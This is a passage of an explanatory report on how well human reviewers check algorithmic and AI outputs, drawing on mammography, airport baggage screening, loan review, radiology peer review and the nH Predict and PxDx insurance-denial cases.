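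That does not rule out a modest decline in cancer detection. The odds of catching a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women read, with an interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to 0.92, with an interval of about 0.79 to 1.03. A reader who started with a hit rate of 81%, the share of these cancers that screening found, would end at about 80%, with an interval of 77% to just under 82%. About 1% of the women had cancer, so even a fall to 77% would mean only about 0.4 more missed cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 14 fewer recalls.

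Taylor Phillips and colleagues also discuss a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that did find a small decline in cancers detected, of 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000. That study was purely observational, whereas in the English trial the pattern held whichever end of the batch a reader started from.

The English readers set their own pace and chose when to rest, so we can't tell from the results how readers would perform if they had to continue while tired. In an airport study that Taylor Phillips and colleagues cite, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their breaks detected simulated threats as well as those on the usual 20-minute spells. Both studies suggest that control over breaks may matter more than a strict limit on session length.

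They also weaken the laboratory case for compulsory short breaks. After a break, mammogram readers went back to recalling more women but did not find more cancers. Taylor Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. A person reviewing AI outputs who objects less as the day goes on may likewise be getting more accurate or less careful, and the only way to tell is to measure both the hit rate and the false objection rate.

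English readers also have several conditions that advocates want for AI reviewers. They read at least 5,000 cases a year, compare their results with those of their peers and take an annual test. Their centres review cancers that appear between screenings. These conditions may help keep their hit rate steady, but the trial can't show whether they do, because it didn't vary any of them.

### Feedback that helps and feedback that hurts

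Hospitals and clinics often use "audit and feedback", which means giving health professionals data on how their practice compares with a target. *Audit and feedback* (2025) is the latest review of the method by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and covers research up to June 2020. Earlier Cochrane reviews supported the method. The 2025 review rates the evidence as moderate in quality and recommends more research on which features make feedback most effective. It also notes that the effect may change when organisations combine feedback with education or reminders.

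This kind of feedback usually differs from outcome feedback. A doctor might learn that she offers a recommended test to 60% of eligible patients when the target is 80%, which describes a habit but not whether any particular decision turned out well. Similarly, a loan reviewer might get a monthly report showing that they opened the applicant's file in 40% of cases. A bank could produce such a report without waiting years to see whether borrowers default. The report also wouldn't keep reminding reviewers that the AI is nearly always right. In the laboratory, such reminders seemed to make people object less. But reviewers could improve their figures by opening files without reading them.

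Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 estimates of feedback's effect on performance, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

If the estimates roughly followed a normal curve, an average of 0.41 with a third of them below zero would imply a standard deviation of nearly one, more than twice the average. Some of this variation must be chance, because each estimate rests on an average of about 39 observations, but Kluger and DeNisi found that sampling error couldn't explain all the harmful results. The difference between praise and criticism doesn't explain them either. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that good and bad news differ in their average effect.

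Their theory is that feedback works less well when it draws attention from the task to the self. A reviewer who learns that they missed a forged payslip, and where the forgery showed, has something to look for next time, while one who learns that they rank eleventh out of twelve may think mainly about their standing. The interventions covered many kinds of task, so they provide no estimate for AI review, but they give an organisation good reason to try feedback on some of its reviewers first and measure whether their hit rate rises.

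### Repetition today, variety over the year

Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, studied work much like the loan reviewer's. Shinsei Bank in Japan had divided home loan processing into short tasks, such as typing in part of an application or requesting a credit report. The data covered 111 workers who completed 598,393 of these tasks over two and a half years, averaging under three minutes each.

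A computer assigned the tasks, usually keeping workers on the same stage of the process but moving them when a backlog built up elsewhere. According to the bank's managers, workers couldn't ask for variety and didn't receive it as a reward. This makes it less likely that better workers got more varied work, although the bank didn't assign variety at random.

Within a day, repetition made workers faster. Staats and Gino calculate that someone who did the same task all day would complete the hundredth one about 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% for someone who had divided the day among four tasks. Switching also slowed people down temporarily. Over longer periods, variety made workers faster. After 10,000 tasks, a worker with experience spread over four stages would be 23% faster than one who had done only one. These figures come from a statistical model, not a direct comparison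 of two groups, and most workers had done fewer than 10,000 tasks. Staats and Gino suggest keeping people on one task during the day and changing it from day to day.

The study measured speed, which limits what it can show about rubber-stamping. Staats and Gino say that quality was high and varied little, so they couldn't test whether variety affects errors. In data entry, a faster worker may well be a better one. But the last stage of the process was credit approval, which is close to AI review. A worker looked at standards that the computer had marked green, yellow or red, approved or rejected the application accordingly, and could send doubtful cases to a manager. The fastest way to do this is to follow the colours without thinking.

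Workers can have an incentive to hurry even without a target. Those at the bank earned an hourly wage and had no quota, but on Saturdays they could go home once the day's work was done, and they completed tasks faster than on any other day.

Too much variety may slow learning. *A Matter of Balance* (2009) analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks by 88 people at a software support firm. Specialisation made them more productive, while variety helped only up to a point. The study again measured productivity, not errors caught.

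Restaurant inspection records come closer to measuring what a reviewer notices. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that in Florida from 2003 to 2010, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Returning inspectors may have grown friendly with the owner or stopped noticing familiar problems. Or inspectors may look for different things, and the restaurant may have already fixed what the returning inspector cares about.

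If any of these explanations is right, an organisation would gain by changing who reviews what. A bank could rotate reviewers among branches, so that no one checks the same loan officers' files for years. Rotation differs from giving each reviewer a more varied day, since the Florida inspectors could have had varied schedules and still become lenient towards restaurants they knew.

### When people overrule the system

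The studies so far provide little evidence about authority, because patent examiners and mammogram readers already have the right to object. Research on managers who can overrule an algorithm tests whether doing so improves decisions.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation. Hoffman and colleagues explain that relying on the test reduces human bias and error but may waste what managers know about an applicant that the test misses. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. This suggests that many of their exceptions reflected bias or mistakes, because exceptions based mainly on useful knowledge should have led to hires that were at least as good.

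Nobody assigned managers at random to overrule the test, however, and some exceptions may not have been overrides. If the best-scoring applicant turns down an offer, the manager has to hire someone with a lower score. This will happen more at unpleasant workplaces, which may also struggle to keep good staff, so poor retention that seems to result from managers' overrides could result from the workplace instead.

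A field experiment can avoid this problem by varying whether people have discretion. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, ran one at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides lowered profit overall but raised it for some products. The merchants apparently had useful knowledge that the tool lacked, but they also overrode its decisions in cases where they had no such knowledge.

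Even good reviewers can produce this result. When only 2% of outputs were wrong, about three-quarters of careful Reviewer B's overrides in the earlier example introduced an error. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, those overrides would lower profit in a field experiment, although B caught 80% of the errors. If 20% of outputs were wrong, most of B's overrides would be right and would raise profit. A loss from overrides therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, because the system may be right too often for their level of skill.

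The result of an experiment also depends on whether a very costly error happens to occur during it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. The £0.01 listings cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Catching one error like these could save more money than many needless overrides lose, but a field experiment might never include such an error. Some firms have people monitor their algorithms for this sort of reason. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms at Zalando, a large European online retailer, price the vast majority of products while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

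These findings don't show that reviewers would do better without the authority to override. A reviewer who can't override the system can only rubber-stamp its outputs and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, has little reason to become informed. Discretion makes engagement possible, but reviewers still need to know when their judgment is better than the system's, and the hiring managers and merchants often didn't.

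These studies also don't test real authority as defined here, which would require comparing employees who face trouble for overriding with employees who don't. They compare more discretion with less, or frequent overriding with rare overriding. Removing the penalty for overriding should lead to more overrides. Decisions will improve if reviewers had been keeping quiet about errors they were sure of, but may get worse if the penalty mostly discouraged hunches.

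An organisation can investigate this with its own cases. A retailer could keep the algorithm's price for a random sample of the products that merchants wanted to reprice, use the merchants' prices for the rest, and compare sales. This would show for which products the merchants' judgment improves on the algorithm's prices, and the retailer could limit overrides to those products or tell merchants where they tend to go wrong. A British lender couldn't safely do the same with loan applicants, because under the ICO's draft guidance a reviewer must be able to change the outcome of each decision, and a reviewer's objection would have no effect in the random sample.

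## Planted test cases and audits of reviewer quality

An employer can recheck a reviewer's overrides with fairly little work because there are few of them. In the earlier example, rechecking careful Reviewer B's 65 overrides would reveal every wrong rejection. B's hit rate is harder to measure because B's four missed errors are among 935 approvals. An auditor who rechecks 100 of those approvals at random has a 64% chance of finding no missed errors. Reviewer A, who approves everything unread, would have a 12% chance of passing the same audit.

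If 2% of cases contain errors, an auditor must recheck 2,500 cases to see how a reviewer handles 50 real errors, which takes 208 hours at five minutes per case. Planted test cases avoid most of this work because the organisation already knows the answers.

The idea of planting test cases is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the basic principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Companies that pay people to label data also commonly mix in items with known answers to check the labellers' work.

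### How to plant a case

The past mistakes of a bank's own system are a good source of errors to plant in its loan queue, since they are realistic by definition. Airports have had more trouble with realism, because Threat Image Projection places the fictional weapon at a random spot in the image of a passing bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third looked wrong in some way. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

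If screeners can recognise the plants, their scores may be a poor measure of whether they would find a real weapon. To test this, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Weapons that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to find, but without them the airport's miss rate on planted images would have risen only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. Leaving out simple bags made much more difference, lowering the detection rate by about ten percentage points. So the scores were too high mainly because many plants were easy to find, and much less because they looked fake. A bank would have the same problem if it tested its reviewers by planting only applications with no income figure.

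The bank then has to mix in the seeded cases at unpredictable points. It can invent a whole application, or take a real one and change the AI's recommendation. Airports use similar methods to test baggage screeners. Screeners of hold baggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the system can show them a prepared image of an entire bag. Screeners of cabin baggage can see the luggage in front of them, so the system has to alter the image of a real bag.

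An error planted in a real case could affect the real decision. In cabin baggage screening, a screener who reports a planted weapon must inspect the bag again without it, since the bag might also contain a real one. A bank that alters a real recommendation should likewise hold back the decision until the reviewer has seen the original, whether or not they caught the planted error, so that no applicant loses a loan because of a test. Invented applications avoid this risk, but the bank still has to keep them out of its accounts.

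Immediate feedback after a planted threat helps screeners learn. But Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues warn in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that screeners who only ever meet planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no plant. Similarly, a loan reviewer who objects to a recommendation and then sees "this was not a test" might drop a valid objection. Giving reviewers their results in batches would avoid this and make it harder for them to work out which cases are plants.

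The last step is to score reviewers on false alarms as well as hits, because a hit rate alone rewards people who object to everything. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some cabin baggage screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted image, while others did so on up to 19% of such bags. Few, if any, of those alarms can have been for real weapons. For hold baggage, half the planted images showed harmless bags, which also gave each screener a false alarm rate. A bank can get an equivalent measure by rechecking the cases where reviewers overrode the AI.

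### How many plants are enough

With n planted errors and a hit rate of h, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

If a reviewer catches 80% of 50 planted cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 246 planted cases. If two reviewers see 50 planted cases each, their hit rates have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

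An organisation needs only a handful of planted errors to find out whether a reviewer reads the files at all, but it needs hundreds to rank the reviewers who do. A handful is enough because someone who catches 80% of errors has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing five in a row.

Airport data show how hard it is to rank reviewers by their hit rates on planted cases. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rates on odd and even days. If the scores reflect lasting differences between people, the two rates should agree. Among 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The cabin plants were so easy that nearly everyone did well, so scores differed little between screeners. The hold-baggage plants were harder, and experts had graded the bags by difficulty.

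Buser and colleagues had much more data, with 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 cabin screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. Reliability grew with the number of plants as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

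kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many plants. The airport needed the following numbers per screener:

| Reliability | Plants needed in the first half-year | Plants needed in the eighth half-year | Screeners with too few in the eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

Test designers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Most screeners had seen too few planted test cases by the end for their scores to meet that standard. Yet EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, so some will face these consequences only because of good or bad luck.

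The scores became less reliable because the average hit rate rose above 90%, which left smaller differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or just more familiar with the planted images. At the average rate, a screener who stayed for all four years would have seen about 2,760 planted images. These came from two libraries, each showing about 250 items from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

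The airport planted weapons in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a loan reviewer who spends five minutes on each case would take about 290 hours, or seven to eight working weeks, to see 100 planted cases. A bank could therefore score its reviewers a few times a year. It might need fewer planted cases than the airport, because reviewers who differ widely in how much they read are easier to tell apart than screeners who all look at every bag.

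### Whether the scores predict real performance

Airports can compare screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which screeners found 79% of the items. For screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images, the odds of finding the item were nearly 50% higher, which would take a screener from 79% to about 85%.

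Screeners found a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real weapons. Evidence is also mixed on whether these scores rank screeners correctly. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a moderate correlation with covert tests in one set of data and none in another. Screeners averaged only about 2.5 covert tests each in four years, which is too few to score individuals, but the pooled results can be used to check whether planted-image scores reflect real detection. A bank could run a similar check by submitting fictitious applications of a kind that its AI is known to misjudge.

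British breast screening uses an open test instead. All readers must take part in PERFORMS, which has sent out sets of 60 difficult mammograms twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*). Readers learn the right answers when they finish a set, and they also see how they compare with their peers. Those who score far below the others are offered support and training.

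The test can expose very large differences between readers. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues gave 38 cases to 110 readers from six countries. Readers detected 74% of the cancers on average, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Each reader saw only 18 breasts with cancer, so the margin of error for an average reader is about 20 points. That can't explain a score of zero, but it is too wide a margin for ranking most of the readers.

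Scores on the test predict results in real screening only loosely. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, the correlation between cancers found in the test and cancers found in practice was 0.18. Readers who had done exceptionally badly on at least one test set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the rest. The true correlation is probably stronger, because chance also affects the real screening figures. A reader who saw the minimum of 4,500 women in three years would find about 35 cancers, give or take six by chance.

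An open test is also a limited check for rubber-stamping, because reviewers know they are being tested and it measures what they can do when they try. Test cases hidden in their normal work measure what they do in an ordinary week. Using both would help an organisation find out why its reviewers miss errors. A loan reviewer who catches 80% of errors in an open test but 30% of hidden ones knows how to spot errors but isn't looking for them, so more training is unlikely to help.

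Test sets may improve performance as well as measure it, but the evidence is weak. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compares the cancer detection rates of 41 readers over two periods around their first year of testing. Readers who found more of the test's cancers improved more in practice (correlation 0.69). But those who were worse at clearing healthy women in the test also improved more, so some of the gain may have come from being more willing to recall women. Chen and colleagues describe a special set meant to reduce unnecessary recalls. The 317 readers who took ordinary sets before and after it had a lower recall rate in the later ordinary set, although the two ordinary sets may have differed in difficulty.

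### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Reviewers may score well on planted test cases and still miss kinds of error that the organisation didn't think to plant. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this gap for AI-written software but reports no experiment.

Ghanem suggests planting flaws from a source other than the AI that wrote the code, and then comparing two miss rates:

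ρ = (miss rate on the AI's own flaws) / (miss rate on the planted flaws)

If ρ is 1, the planted flaws are a fair guide to real performance. Suppose that a programmer misses 20% of planted flaws but 50% of the AI's own. Then ρ is 50/20, or 2.5, and the programmer's hit rate is 80% on the planted flaws but only 50% on the AI's own. Ghanem expects ρ to be above 1 when people see the AI's verdict before forming their own, because they may adopt its assumptions. ρ may also differ between types of flaw, so Ghanem recommends calculating it separately for each type, and again whenever the model changes.

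Working out ρ requires a list of the flaws the AI itself introduced, including the ones reviewers missed, and finding the missed ones takes the kind of audit that planting was supposed to avoid. But a company wouldn't need to audit each reviewer separately. It could pool the whole team's work on one sample of code, check that sample thoroughly, and use the result to judge how far to trust reviewers' scores on planted flaws.

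Planting realistic flaws in software seems feasible. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems searched real open-source code containing 63 planted vulnerabilities. They found 54 of them, along with 18 real flaws nobody had known about. The contest tested machines, so it doesn't show how well planted flaws would measure human reviewers. Companies would also need a reliable way to remove every planted flaw before release, since one that slipped through could let an attacker in.

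Ghanem also proposes tracking reviewers' catch rates on planted flaws over time, keeping the plants secret, and changing them regularly. Changing the plants makes them harder to memorise, but it does less to reduce reviewers' incentive to hunt for them. That incentive grows with the rewards attached to catch rates, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict.

### Measuring reviewers and making errors less rare

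Planted errors let an organisation measure its reviewers. They also make errors more common, which led people to find more of them in laboratory searches. These two purposes call for different numbers of plants. In the earlier example, planting 50 errors among 1,000 outputs raised error prevalence from 2% to 6.7%. Spreading the same 50 over 10,000 outputs would raise it only to about 2.5%. The margin of error would be 11 points in both cases, but the second would do little to change what reviewers expect.

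Airports get both effects because real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees was planted as a test. A bank whose AI is wrong 2% of the time would have to plant many more errors to change the mix as much. At the rate that worked in Becker and colleagues' experiments, reviewers would spend a sixth of their time on planted cases.

The second effect can also distort the measurement. If frequent planted cases make reviewers more alert, their scores measure only how well they work while cases are being planted. A bank that plants many cases for one month a year and then stops will probably overestimate its reviewers' hit rate for the other eleven months. Planting a few cases throughout the year would give a more accurate figure.

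There is better evidence that planted images measure screeners' performance than that they improve it. Neither Buser and colleagues nor Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't, so their results can't show whether planting helps airports catch real weapons. The evidence that it does comes mostly from the laboratory searches.

### Scoring colleagues or learning from them

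Organisations that don't want to invent cases can ask colleagues to check each other's real work. Radiologists in the United States have done this for about two decades through RADPEER, a programme from the American College of Radiology. A radiologist who reads a patient's new scan also looks at a colleague's report on the previous one. *Quality care and safety know no borders* explains that the reviewing radiologist then scores their agreement with the report from 1 to 4. They are checking a person's work, not an AI's, but the task is similar because they judge whether an existing conclusion is right.

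The scores contained little information. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a study in which ten radiologists reviewed nearly 1,700 randomly chosen cases in a year. They found no discrepancy in 97% of the cases, a minor one in 44, and no major ones. Each radiologist had about four minor discrepancies on average, and chance alone could easily give any one of them between one and nine. The radiologists may have been excellent, but their colleagues may also have been skimming the old scans or reluctant to mark each other down. Nobody can tell from agreement rates which explanation is right, and the same was true for the Spanish police officers who followed VioGén.

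The ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* acknowledges that nobody has shown that score-based review meaningfully improves radiologists' performance or validly measures it. Radiologists have also described being scored as awkward and anxiety-provoking, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*.

Many departments have therefore switched to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases and discuss them without giving scores. Under an ACR checklist for these schemes, departments should minimise blame, include "great calls" as well as mistakes, and take cases from everyday work instead of choosing them at random. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes an abdominal imaging department where a committee of colleagues meets every month to review the submitted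 cases.

Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*, found that the average number of participants per month rose from 5.0 to 35.2 after their department switched to peer learning. Submissions rose from 3 discrepancies to 36 learning opportunities. Radiologists were evidently much more willing to discuss errors when these weren't scored, although the figures don't show that they made fewer. In a survey reported in the ACR's *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement*, more than half of respondents already used peer learning. But only about 6% of the members contacted replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

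Peer learning can't replace measurement, because people choose which cases to submit. Thirty-six submissions could come from a department that makes many mistakes or from one that discusses them freely. According to the ACR's *RADPEER* page, a successor will combine routine peer review with peer learning. An organisation that reviews AI outputs could instead combine hidden test cases, to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, with unscored meetings to discuss the real errors that come to light. Reviewers might resent the test cases less if the organisation told them, as airports do, that it plants them, and reported scores privately. Errors discussed in the meetings could become the next test cases, which would keep the tests close to the AI's actual failures.

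## Case reports from two health insurers

Employers rarely publish what they reward or punish their reviewers for, but journalists obtained some internal documents from two American health insurers. At both, a computer indicated when the insurer could stop paying or refuse to pay, and a person had to agree. A reviewer who rubber-stamped the computer's output was therefore refusing payment without examining the case.

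### What nH Predict does

nH Predict estimates how long someone will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought in 2020. naviHealth manages such stays for insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older people. According to reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

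UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it describe how the company divides coverage decisions between care coordinators and physicians. About 1,500 coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stay and use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. A coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them, and must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who decide.

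On paper, then, coordinators could override the prediction whenever a patient needed longer.

### A target tied to the prediction

In 2022, naviHealth told coordinators to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%, according to internal documents obtained by STAT and summarised in Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023). According to one training document, if a nurse thought a patient wasn't safe to leave, staff were to explain that the projection came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

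For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. The target makes more sense as an average over many patients, and STAT's *Denied by AI* does call it an "overall target", but it is still very strict. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients with an average predicted stay of 16.6 days, and the predictions are right on average but typically miss by eight days in either direction (an invented figure). A coordinator who approved exactly the days each patient needed would often miss the target by chance. Their average would exceed the prediction by more than 3% about 27% of the time, and by more than 1% about 42% of the time.

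The evidence that naviHealth punished people for missing the target comes from former employees. They told STAT that they risked discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days (quoted in Potter, 2023, *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*). Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, or coordinator, said that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork. Because she gave two reasons, we can't tell whether either alone would have led to her dismissal.

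Court filings add less evidence than they seem to. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that naviHealth disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the tool, but they cite STAT's reporting for this. Elsewhere they make the same allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim first-hand knowledge. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they go further and write that naviHealth evaluates coordinators directly on their adherence to the tool's outputs, but they filed that motion to request the records that would show whether this is true.

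UnitedHealth replies that staff use the tool as a guide and not to decide coverage. Its statement to Ars Technica didn't mention the target.

If the former employees are right, this is the clearest example so far of AI review without real authority. In the checking model, the target raises k, the personal penalty for overriding. Lynch knew that the tool ignored other illnesses, and setbacks such as pneumonia. The target discourages checking and, worse, may lead a coordinator in her position to follow a prediction even after examining the case closely and concluding that the prediction is wrong. More training or better feedback on errors wouldn't help, because the coordinator has already spotted the error.

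### How a coordinator's target could affect a physician's decision

UnitedHealth's main defence is that only physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It argues that coordinators' performance targets are therefore irrelevant. It has also offered documents to show that physicians' pay does not depend on how many requests they deny.

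Coordinators influence which cases the physicians see and when. Suppose that a physician never looks at the prediction and wrongly ends coverage in 10% of reviews. A patient who has four reviews then has a 34% chance of wrongly losing coverage. A target for length of stay gives coordinators a reason to schedule reviews early and refer more cases, and each referral is another chance of a denial. One former case manager told STAT that a supervisor had told her to restart the review as soon as a patient won an appeal. She said another denial nearly always followed.

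Some physicians were also given the prediction. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, states in her declaration that from 2019, staff who reviewed requests for nursing home admission ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a physician. naviHealth stopped this in May 2023. The company maintains that physicians never relied on the reports to deny care, but the experiments on AI advice give reason to doubt that people can ignore a number they have just seen.

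In at least one case, according to records obtained by STAT, a physician serving as a naviHealth medical director cited nH Predict's estimate when arguing that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The tool had estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. A judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019 under a different insurer, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so it shows only that a physician could use the prediction this way.

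### The Lokken lawsuit

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose coverage ended after 19 days of therapy, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 along with another family. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

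In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026), a magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth had to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and physicians since November 2017, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the nH Predict tool. It could withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. The judge rejected the argument that only the physicians' records mattered, finding the coordinators' records "directly relevant", but left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

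No court has answered that question yet. On 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court still has to decide whether the families can sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position.

The records may not show whether naviHealth punished people for missing the target. A personnel director at UnitedHealth stated that employee files generally omit informal reprimands and managers' notes, and give the reasons for a dismissal only as broad codes such as "involuntary". The files would therefore contain little evidence of an employee changing their behaviour after a supervisor spoke to them informally.

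### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

The 90% error rate that headlines often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, where the plaintiffs allege, again "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source is a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people under 65. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals.

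If few people appeal, even a very high success rate is weak evidence about the other denials. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of appeals they win. If we count a denial as wrong when the appeal succeeds and correct when it fails, the share of all denials that were wrong is at least ar, if every unappealed denial was correct, and at most 1 − a(1 − r), if every unappealed denial was wrong.

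| | Appealed | Appeals won | Wrong denials, at least | Wrong denials, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The true figure is probably well inside these ranges. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate too high an estimate for all denials. But very ill people with strong cases may be the least able to appeal.

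A successful appeal doesn't always mean the denial was an error either, because the patient may have supplied new evidence, and a failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her appeals to UnitedHealthcare and to an outside reviewer before a judge ordered the insurer to pay for her whole stay. If she had given up after the second refusal, her denial would have been recorded as correct.

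nH Predict predicts how long people stay, and a physician decides whether they qualify, so even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure the tool's error rate. The count would also miss cases where the insurer paid for days a patient didn't need, because no patient appeals those.

An insurer could estimate how often its reviewers are wrong by asking independent physicians to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, along with some approvals.

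### Cigna's PxDx

The other insurer, Cigna, used much simpler software. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the codes for the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a physician employed by the insurer. PxDx does not learn from data or make predictions, but signing off its denials is comparable to reviewing AI outputs.

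ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

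Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended this as an efficient way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna later wrote on its website that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review happens after treatment, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

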